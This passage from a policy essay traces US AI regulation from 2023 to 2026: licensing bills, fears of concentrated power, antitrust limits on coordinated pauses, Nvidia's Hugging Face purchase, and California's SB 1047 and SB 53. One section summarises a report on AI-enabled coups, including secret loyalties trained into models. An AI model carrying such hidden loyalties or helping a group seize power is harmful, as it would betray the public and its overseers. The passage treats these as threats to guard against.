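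Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023, but Congress never enacted the framework. A lighter bill from Amy Klobuchar and the Republican John Thune would have required transparency reports from companies and let developers of the riskiest systems certify their own compliance. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommended incident reports and outside audits under government supervision, because these would let officials check companies' claims without a much larger staff. California passed a disclosure law in 2025, after its governor had vetoed the more demanding SB 1047.

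Opponents of licensing can claim some of the credit for the disclosure bill, since an agency that only receives reports has no licences to sell or withhold. But Anderljung and colleagues had also wanted standards and reporting before any licence, so a legislator who fully agreed with their paper might have begun with the same bill. The European Union's AI Act falls between disclosure and licensing. It doesn't require a licence for general-purpose models, but it requires tests and incident reports for the riskiest ones, and the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

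The companies that had asked for licences also changed their position. In November 2024 Microsoft and a16z published a joint statement in favour of "responsible market-based approaches", including open-source AI. Microsoft was one of the large companies Andreessen had accused of wanting protection from competitors. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

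This doesn't prove he was insincere in 2023, since control of Washington had changed by 2025 and competition with China had become the main argument in Congress. But it does count against the simplest version of the capture theory, in which a leading company wants licensing because it keeps rivals out. OpenAI had more rivals by 2025, so under that theory it had more reason to ask for licensing.

Proposals to let the government block a model never disappeared completely. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill that would bar developers from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing programme. By 2026 the group led by Steve Bannon also supported requiring government approval for models, and licensing had returned in a federal bill that would also permanently override state AI laws.

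The newsletter writer TheZvi wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that only developers with very large revenues and AI spending would need the full licence. He was reluctant to accept permanent preemption and noted that the bill didn't require companies to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level, but he called the bill "at least a real attempt". Another early analysis concluded that the bill wouldn't kill open-source AI, although the regulator could move the thresholds. Open-source developers would therefore depend on the regulator's restraint, and the regulator would be the kind of board Howard had warned about.

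A licensing law would also have to survive legal challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms or outputs but doesn't rule out regulation. The government would have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because after that the government couldn't take the interest away without a fair procedure.

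## The common fear of concentrated power, 2023 to 2026

Many of the people who fought licensing in 2023 thought it would give more power to companies that already had too much. Whether they campaigned for open weights, civil rights or tougher antitrust enforcement, they broadly agreed that a few firms controlled the advanced chips, cloud computing services, data and leading models, and that a firm with one of these could use it to gain the others.

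### Three routes to one diagnosis

AI Now set out the ethics critics' version of this fear in its April 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power*. The institute argued that the largest technology companies had an advantage in data, because they already recorded what billions of people did online, and in computing, because few others could afford to train a large model. It said they also had a political advantage, because they could present themselves as America's answer to China whenever someone proposed to regulate them.

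*Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) recounts that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The authority worried that a firm controlling a critical input might withhold it from competitors. On 23 July 2024, the heads of the European, British and American antitrust authorities issued the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024), which gave a similar warning about chips, computing, data and expertise.

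Open-weights advocates cared most about the models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American antitrust regulator, supported them. On 10 July 2024 its technology staff wrote that open-weights models could drive innovation, lower costs and give consumers more choice. Two weeks later the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, told start-up founders at Y Combinator, an investment firm, that such models could free them from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", according to Bloomberg's *FTC’s Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024).

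Some of the approval came from unlikely sources. The AI Alliance, an industry group whose founders include IBM and Meta, quoted the staff statement approvingly. The free-market group TechFreedom, in *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024), preferred the FTC's existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices to new state rules for open models. JD Vance, then a Republican senator, had said in February 2024, five months before the statement, that Khan was one of the few people in the Biden administration doing a good job, but he was praising her record in general. In March he wrote that open source was the solution to AI with a left-wing bias, which was not one of Khan's reasons for supporting it. Investors were divided. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist on Microsoft's board, said in July that he hoped Kamala Harris would replace Khan if she became president.

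However, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now", because at least five frontier laboratories kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). His point is fair for models but has little bearing on chips and cloud services, which all the laboratories need.

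### Does openness spread power?

The most damaging criticism of open weights as a remedy for concentrated power came from people who also feared that concentration. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the criticism in a paper they circulated in August 2023, and published a later version in *Nature* in November 2024. Whittaker co-founded AI Now, and West is one of its directors. Another director, Amba Kak, signed Mozilla's statement in favour of openness two months after the first version appeared, so there was disagreement within AI Now itself.

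Widder, Whittaker and West accept that open models offer real benefits because outsiders can examine, reuse and build on them. But a start-up that downloads a free model still has to rent computers to run it, usually from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It probably also uses PyTorch or TensorFlow, free programming tools that began at Meta and Google. Developers everywhere learn these tools, so Meta and Google can easily hire them and absorb their work. Companies also use the word "open" when lobbying for exemptions from rules. The three researchers conclude that openness alone won't make AI more democratic and can even entrench the firms that supply it.

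Open-source advocates usually reply that a downloaded model gives customers an alternative. The original developer can't withdraw the model or raise its price, and several hosting companies can compete to run it. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 made this argument much stronger. Suppose a start-up pays $100 to use a closed model, of which $60 covers computing. With an equally good open model, competition might push the bill down towards $60, and the saving would come out of the model developer's margin. But if the start-up then doubles its use because the service is cheaper, it spends $120 on computing, and the cloud company and the chipmaker earn more than before.

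Both sides can be right about different parts of the industry. In a 2024 review, the United States National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) said open weights were unlikely to change the market for the most advanced models much, because computing power and other resources would remain scarce. Khan said in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator* that the benefits of open weights depended on certain conditions, and her staff had warned in June 2023 that a company might open its models to attract customers and close them once it had enough.

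### Coups and a world authority

For people who expect far more capable AI, market power is the smaller worry. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on AI-enabled coups for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them can refuse. AI that does their work would remove that check. The report describes three ways this could happen:

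- A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its models, which would keep it as governments and armies adopted them.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at planning, cyberattacks or weapons design.

Some researchers recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. Sharing capabilities resembles an antitrust remedy, though it can involve much less than publishing the models' weights.

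Libertarians worry about the institution that would enforce such safeguards worldwide. Bostrom argued in 2019 that if some future technology let small groups destroy civilisation, preventing this might require very effective policing and global governance. He recognised that these could enable tyranny. Thiel, who had helped fund Yudkowsky's institute, told The New York Times in June 2025 that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a totalitarian world state. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

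Concentrated power is a promising common theme because people can fear it without agreeing on a forecast for AI. Gage makes this point about the AI populists, whom she calls "a political-economy faction, not an AI-prediction faction". An antitrust lawyer who expects ordinary software and a researcher who expects superintelligence can both object to one company controlling AI. They agree less about who should control it instead.

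International proposals differ greatly in how much power they would create. One 2023 plan, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would make a single global laboratory the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI. Someone who fears coups has good reason to dislike that, whatever they think about the risk of extinction. An agency that only counted chips and inspected data centres would have much less power, and pause advocates can point out that nuclear inspectors have not become a world government. Libertarians reply that inspectors would have to watch ordinary computing and might later get authority over more of it. Competition officials avoided the problem in their joint statement by promising that each authority's decisions would stay independent, which they could do because they weren't trying to enforce a worldwide limit.

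### When slowing down is a conspiracy

The fear of monopoly and the fear of catastrophe conflict most directly when rival companies agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, the price rises even if they never discussed prices.

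Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a court could see a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because rivals would be promising each other not to build or release new models. Safety may not excuse a pause even under the rule of reason. When a professional body of engineers argued in 1978 that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

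The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop work on it and notify other developers, who would pause similar models until someone had fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. The risk is highest if the companies sign a commitment to pause. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Felstead points out that the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause effective are also the evidence a plaintiff would need.

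Sharing information carries less antitrust risk. The two antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could usually exchange technical details of cyberattacks, and warnings about a model's vulnerabilities look similar. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that discussions of release dates or training budgets carry more risk. Lawfare suggested in March 2026 that fear of antitrust law might explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. The companies could also have been protecting trade secrets.

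### Who would allow an exception

The mildest remedy is guidance on what the agencies would not challenge. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and began asking for comments on new ones in February 2026. Companies can already request an opinion on a particular plan, but according to Just Security, the answer often takes months. Guidance would also bind only the federal agencies. State attorneys general could still sue, and so could private plaintiffs, who can win three times their losses.

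On 23 July 2026 the Democratic senator Adam Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced a bill that would offer more protection. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first described the danger and the restriction to the Justice Department in writing, but they would not need its approval. Companies that were sued would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase the overall danger.

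The bill's list of dangers would appeal to security hawks because it includes theft by China and other adversaries, and to reformers because it includes AI that escapes human control or improves itself. Someone who fears monopoly would see that the Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notices secret. They would also see that the bill says sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, but doesn't repeat this for agreements to delay. Schiff and Banks may have thought the test of purpose made repeating it unnecessary.

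Resistance grew after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September and asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions. Khan and Andrew Ferguson, the Republican Trump had chosen to succeed her, both objected. Khan argued that AI was not exempt from existing law. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Ferguson, speaking for himself, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected. Senators Cruz and Hawley, who had both supported the platform antitrust bill, rejected the idea on the same day as Ferguson. Cruz told executives who thought they were about to destroy the world, "How about, stop," according to a Politico report reposted by Mark (2026) in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking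 ‘antitrust exemption’*.

The other side was just as mixed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) and the Mercatus Center, both free-market groups, asked the agencies for safe harbours covering joint safety work. Their distrust of broad antitrust enforcement led them to Anthropic's side of the argument, whether or not they shared its fears. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and gave no vote count.

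On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of products people pay for. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and don't claim that the executives' safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. A court would still have to find that speeches and posts amounted to an agreement.

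Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to order developers to stop at defined thresholds, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Representative Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat, similarly demanded a pause on self-improving AI and criminal liability for developers, as The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) recounts. Such a law would let progressives support a slowdown without trusting a cartel, but it would lose libertarians' support, because they dislike a compulsory halt even more than a private one.

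### Nvidia buys Hugging Face

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face gave the alliance a chance to act on its concern about concentrated power. Hugging Face runs the main website for publishing and downloading open models. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. Nvidia counted more than 18 million users and 3 million models on the site. It promised to keep the site open to everyone and not to require developers to use Nvidia hardware (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*).

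The best-documented challenge to Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face has come from the Justice Department. Two people told Reuters that department officials had asked whether Nvidia would capture a "fundamental distribution point" for AI (*US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, NDTV). The department's wider investigation of Nvidia began under Biden and continued under Trump. Its questions about the purchase don't mean it objects, and it may never sue. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* describes the officials' questions in detail but names no campaign group, open-source developer or competitor who opposed the sale. Some may have complained in private, and others could still object, since Nvidia doesn't expect to complete the purchase until the first half of 2027.

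Open-source developers have reasons to stay quiet about the sale. They would get a richer host for their work, and Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) called the price "a massive validation of open-source AI". Some of Nvidia's competitors may be conflicted too, because Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel all invested in Hugging Face in 2023 and would profit from the sale if they kept their shares.

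The deal also fits Widder, Whittaker and West's argument closely. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run free models, so it has a strong incentive to keep the models open. It has less incentive to help them run well on AMD's chips. Nvidia could favour its own chips without closing anything, by choosing the default settings or making the site's software work best on them.

The camps would probably want different remedies. An open-source developer might accept a binding promise to treat all chips equally, while an antitrust progressive would ask who would check compliance in ten years. In December 2021 Khan's FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, which licenses chip designs to Nvidia's competitors, even though Nvidia had promised to keep Arm's licensing open. Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later.

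## California's SB 1047 and SB 53, 2024 to 2025

Supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 both said they were fighting concentrated power. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive AI models test them for catastrophic dangers and answer in court if they were careless. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, and several people and companies that had opposed the first bill accepted the second.

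### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It therefore did not cover a model that cost $60 million to train, however capable the model was. The bill also covered new versions of covered models if the retraining took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

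Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm" and when it would order a shutdown. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It did not include harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

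Before release, the developer had to assess the model, add safeguards and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

Under SB 1047, developers judged the risk themselves and did not need a licence, but the attorney general could dispute their judgement in court. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation ($10 million for a $100 million training run), and 30 per cent for later violations. A court could also award damages. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would partly rely on comparing the developer's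 safety plan with those of its competitors.

The whistleblower rules let an employee warn the attorney general about a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut off their access.

The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that couldn't afford to rent large companies' computers. The first step would have been only a 14-member group to plan the cluster, and only if legislators funded it.

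### Amendments in the summer of 2024

The first version of SB 1047 was more demanding. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer would have had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, and certify its answer to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't rule them out, the full set of safeguards would have applied. This version had no cost threshold, and it covered models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, even if they were trained with fewer.

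In June the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee replaced this scheme with a duty to guard against "unreasonable risk". Its staff also noticed a problem with retraining. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training used about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI's guidance implied that roughly 200,000, or 65 million times fewer, could begin to change a model's behaviour. Yet the original developer would stay responsible for altered copies until someone had used nearly a third of the original threshold to retrain them. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much alteration. Their remedy was to let the regulator change the retraining threshold later.

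Anthropic wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on 23 July that it could support SB 1047 if legislators amended it, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Anthropic wanted the state to punish companies after serious harm instead of supervising them beforehand, and it opposed the new office. A Meta representative told the newspaper that the bill was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix".

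Wiener made many of the changes Anthropic had asked for. The August version dropped the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury, and it limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. An existing agency would write the regulations, and a nine-member board would approve them. On 21 August Dario Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic did not endorse the bill, but no other leading AI company came as close to doing so.

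The August drafters also put the new $10 million figure, apparently by mistake, into the definition of an altered copy for which the original developer stayed responsible. Read literally, the definition left out a copy someone had retrained for $50,000, the cheap alteration the committee staff had worried about. The developer's safety plan would still have had to consider such retraining.

### The two sides

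Three groups sponsored SB 1047 for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund pointed to researchers' warnings about extinction and to signs that the next models might have dangerous new abilities. Encode Justice, a youth group, stressed that the rules would affect only models more expensive than any yet released. Economic Security California Action was worried about competition, and told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and the large models, which put smaller companies at a disadvantage.

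Economic Security California Action had good reason to like the first version of SB 1047, which would have required cloud companies and model developers to publish their prices and treat customers equally. That requirement was gone by August, but the group kept supporting the bill, perhaps because it still included CalCompute.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited AI researchers, supported SB 1047 because they feared what more capable systems might do. Elon Musk, whose company xAI could have been subject to the bill, called it "a tough call" but said the state should regulate AI as it does any technology that might endanger the public. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill. In September, actors wrote to Newsom to thank him for two bills he had just signed protecting performers from digital copies of themselves, and said SB 1047 was about protecting everyone.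 According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged him to sign, several of them at odds with their employers.

OpenAI told Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and might drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Meta feared that developers would stop publishing open weights if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. According to From the New World, a newsletter that also opposed the bill, Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it and the AI Alliance published a statement opposing it. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with the investment firm Y Combinator warning that "vague language" could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's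 *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill in California* (2024). Some of the hostility was personal. When someone listed the effective altruist groups behind the bill, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, replied "EA just doing EA things," Fortune (2024) reported.

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, argued that SB 1047 would punish developers for misuse they couldn't foresee. She also thought its shutdown rule would discourage people from building on open models, which university researchers depend on. By August the rule applied only to copies the developer controlled, so it no longer directly affected downloaded models. Her objection about liability was stronger, because developers still had to take care over what their models might enable.

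KQED reported that the bill's opponents in Congress included three Democrats from the San Francisco Bay Area: Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Nancy Pelosi, who called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Wiener answered that he was only asking laboratories to do the safety tests they had already publicly promised. Khanna's positions are hard to predict from his camp, since he opposed this bill but two years later demanded a pause and criminal liability, which went much further.

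The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies by treating models built on existing ones more lightly than new ones. The largest companies apparently didn't expect to benefit. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, IBM opposed it outright, and every major AI company either lobbied against it or belonged to a trade group that did. Membership doesn't prove that a company agreed with its trade group, but no big technology company had publicly supported the bill.

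The California Chamber of Commerce assembled a wider business coalition. By June the list of registered opponents included land title companies and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply equipment for roadworks. These businesses were unlikely to train a frontier model, so their opposition is better evidence of the Chamber's reach than of the bill's likely effects.

### Where AI ethics groups stood

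AI ethics critics were largely absent from SB 1047's registered supporters and opponents. Neither AI Now nor DAIR, Gebru's institute, appears on the April or June list. The June analysis quotes the principles of TechEquity, a group that works on technology's effects on jobs and housing, but doesn't list it as a supporter or opponent. The closest groups to these critics on the lists were the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, two digital rights groups that registered as "support if amended". Among unions, a council of iron workers supported the bill outright in April, and SEIU California, which represents service workers, did so in June.

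Another bill that year, AB 2930 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, suited the ethics critics better, and a critic with limited time could reasonably have focused on it instead. It would have required companies to assess automated tools for unfair effects and to tell people when such a tool was making an important decision about them. It covered the hiring and housing software that ethics researchers had studied for years, whereas SB 1047 dealt with disasters that hadn't happened. AB 2930 died at the end of August 2024 without reaching the governor.

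### The votes and the veto

SB 1047 passed the legislature comfortably, though its margins shrank as lobbying increased. The Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) records that Republicans including Diane Dixon withheld their votes in committee in June. The Assembly passed the final version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the 48. The opponents had lost every important vote, and only a veto by Newsom could now stop the bill.

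Newsom (2024) raised two main objections in his veto message. He thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it chose its targets by size, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a system, so it would impose strict standards on a large model doing something trivial but none on a smaller one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

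The first objection is partly right. Starting in 2027, the state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, which partly addresses Newsom's worry that the rules would go out of date. But it couldn't have lowered the $100 million threshold, and the Assembly's staff had already warned that a fall in training costs might force legislators to change the law. Letting the agency change both thresholds would have been an obvious fix.

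Two opposing groups could agree with Newsom's second objection, so he didn't have to choose between them. The Chamber of Commerce had complained that SB 1047 regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". AI ethics critics also want rules about applications, but much stricter ones than the Chamber wants. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener complained the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

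Newsom's concessions mattered for the next attempt. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and said developers must adopt safety protocols. He also rejected the claims that there was no problem to solve and that a state had no business regulating risks to national security. The veto gave OpenAI the result it wanted, even though Newsom rejected the second claim, a version of which OpenAI had relied on heavily. The Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom, and CalChamber added that it expected work on new standards in 2025.

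### How SB 53 was built

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that experts including Li, who had campaigned against it, would help California develop "workable guardrails". She led the work with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025.

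The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents to the government, that outside researchers have legal protection when they test models, and that employees be free to report dangers. It didn't endorse any bill. Its reasoning was close to Newsom's demand for evidence, since officials can't base rules on what happens inside the laboratories if nobody has to tell them. People who expect a catastrophe and people who expect the disclosures to show there is little to fear can both accept that argument.

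The three sponsors of SB 1047 had promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working for AI safety laws. Two of them, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, went on to sponsor SB 53 with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The alliance between people worried about catastrophe and people worried about market power therefore survived a defeat, unlike many coalitions in earlier technology fights.

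Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with only the least disputed parts of the old bill, CalCompute and whistleblower protections. In July, after the report came out, he added requirements that developers publish safety plans and report incidents. He also proposed outside audits from 2030 but removed them before the final vote. Developers had to follow the plans they published, and the state could fine them if they didn't. Unlike the old bill, SB 53 did not forbid developers to release a dangerous model.

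SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computation for a training run could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for its first violation.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, without the doubts it had expressed about SB 1047 a year earlier. It still preferred a federal law but expected AI to advance before one passed. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by meeting federal or European standards. The final text allows the state to accept federal rules on incident reports in place of its own, and OpenAI welcomed this after Newsom signed the bill. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, praised the restraint of SB 53's drafters. He and Kokotajlo had hoped for this kind of agreement when they called the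 two sides probable long-run allies.

The Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups remained opposed. People at Andreessen Horowitz did too, and still objected to a state regulating how companies develop models.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some retrained versions | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
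| Safety plan | Write it, follow it, publish it with redactions | The same |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No rule |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days; within 24 hours to an authority if lives are in imminent danger |
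| Whistleblowers | All employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Highest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent, for harmful violations | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Planning group | Planning group |
| Supporters | Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Hinton, Bengio, Musk, SAG-AFTRA; Anthropic with reservations | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project, Anthropic; Meta and OpenAI favourable by the end |
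| Opponents | OpenAI, Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Li, Pelosi, Chamber of Commerce | Chamber of Commerce, technology trade groups, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Outcome | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 |

### Why opponents changed their minds

The obvious explanation is that Wiener removed what the opponents disliked, and it fits the complaints three of them made in 2024. Meta had objected to liability for the misuse of open models, and SB 53 mostly left that liability out. The Chamber of Commerce and Andreessen Horowitz had objected to rules on the technology itself, which SB 53 kept, and they remained opposed.

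OpenAI fits less well. Its main objection had been that the federal government, not a state, should regulate AI, and California was still regulating it in 2025. The clause on federal rules only partly addressed this objection. OpenAI may have cared more about liability than it admitted, or it may have come to think a mild state law was the best it could get.

Newsom's own change of mind is even harder to explain from his stated reasons. He spent much of his veto message criticising thresholds based on computing power, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It is even more tied to size than SB 1047, because it reserves most duties for companies with high revenue, and it also doesn't distinguish between trivial and dangerous uses of a model. SB 53 dropped the ban on risky releases, the audits and the heavy penalties, but Newsom hadn't directly criticised any of these in the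 veto message.

The politics had also changed by September 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and the Senate had just refused to block state AI laws, so Newsom could present California as filling a gap. Most leading developers had signed a European code of practice that committed them to similar safety plans, which made SB 53 easier to comply with. The milder bill may also have looked reasonable to companies partly because the legislature had shown, by passing SB 1047, that it was willing to go further.

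The two bills differed in many ways and reached Newsom a year apart, so nobody can say how much each change mattered. But I think the comparison suggests that some of the industry's opposition was to particular clauses, not to every frontier AI law. Dixon's vote also supports this. She became vice-chair of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and voted for SB 53 in July 2025, according to the committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025), while her fellow Republican Carl DeMaio didn't vote.

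### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York made much the same change within a single bill, the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than California's, and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

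Illinois followed with SB 315, another state bill on frontier developers. In California, the debate moved to who should check what the companies publish, a question Wiener had put off when he dropped audits. Two bills introduced in 2025 addressed it. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and meet standards of conduct. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, who would then have some protection from lawsuits over harm.

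These bills would strain the coalition behind SB 53 in different ways. Registering auditors gives catastrophic-risk reformers and ethics critics a common tool, since an auditor can check a model for bias and for whether it helps people build weapons. The original SB 813 asked both groups to accept more legal protection for companies in return for outside checks. Reformers who trust the certifiers might accept that trade. AI Now, which warned in 2023 about companies choosing their own auditors, would have much less reason to accept it.

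## DeepSeek and the realignment over open weights, from 2025

In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would stop American companies from publishing open weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, published an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's best. Policymakers in Washington then began to worry that American companies were publishing too few open-weight models.

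### Positions before January 2025

The early case for restricting open weights was mostly about misuse. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and the weights soon leaked. That June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Hawley's office, lists their worries as spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. The letter didn't rest on fear of China. In the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, the libertarian analyst Adam Thierer replied that open source was an easy target because officials find it hard to control and some makers of proprietary software would like a competitor gone.

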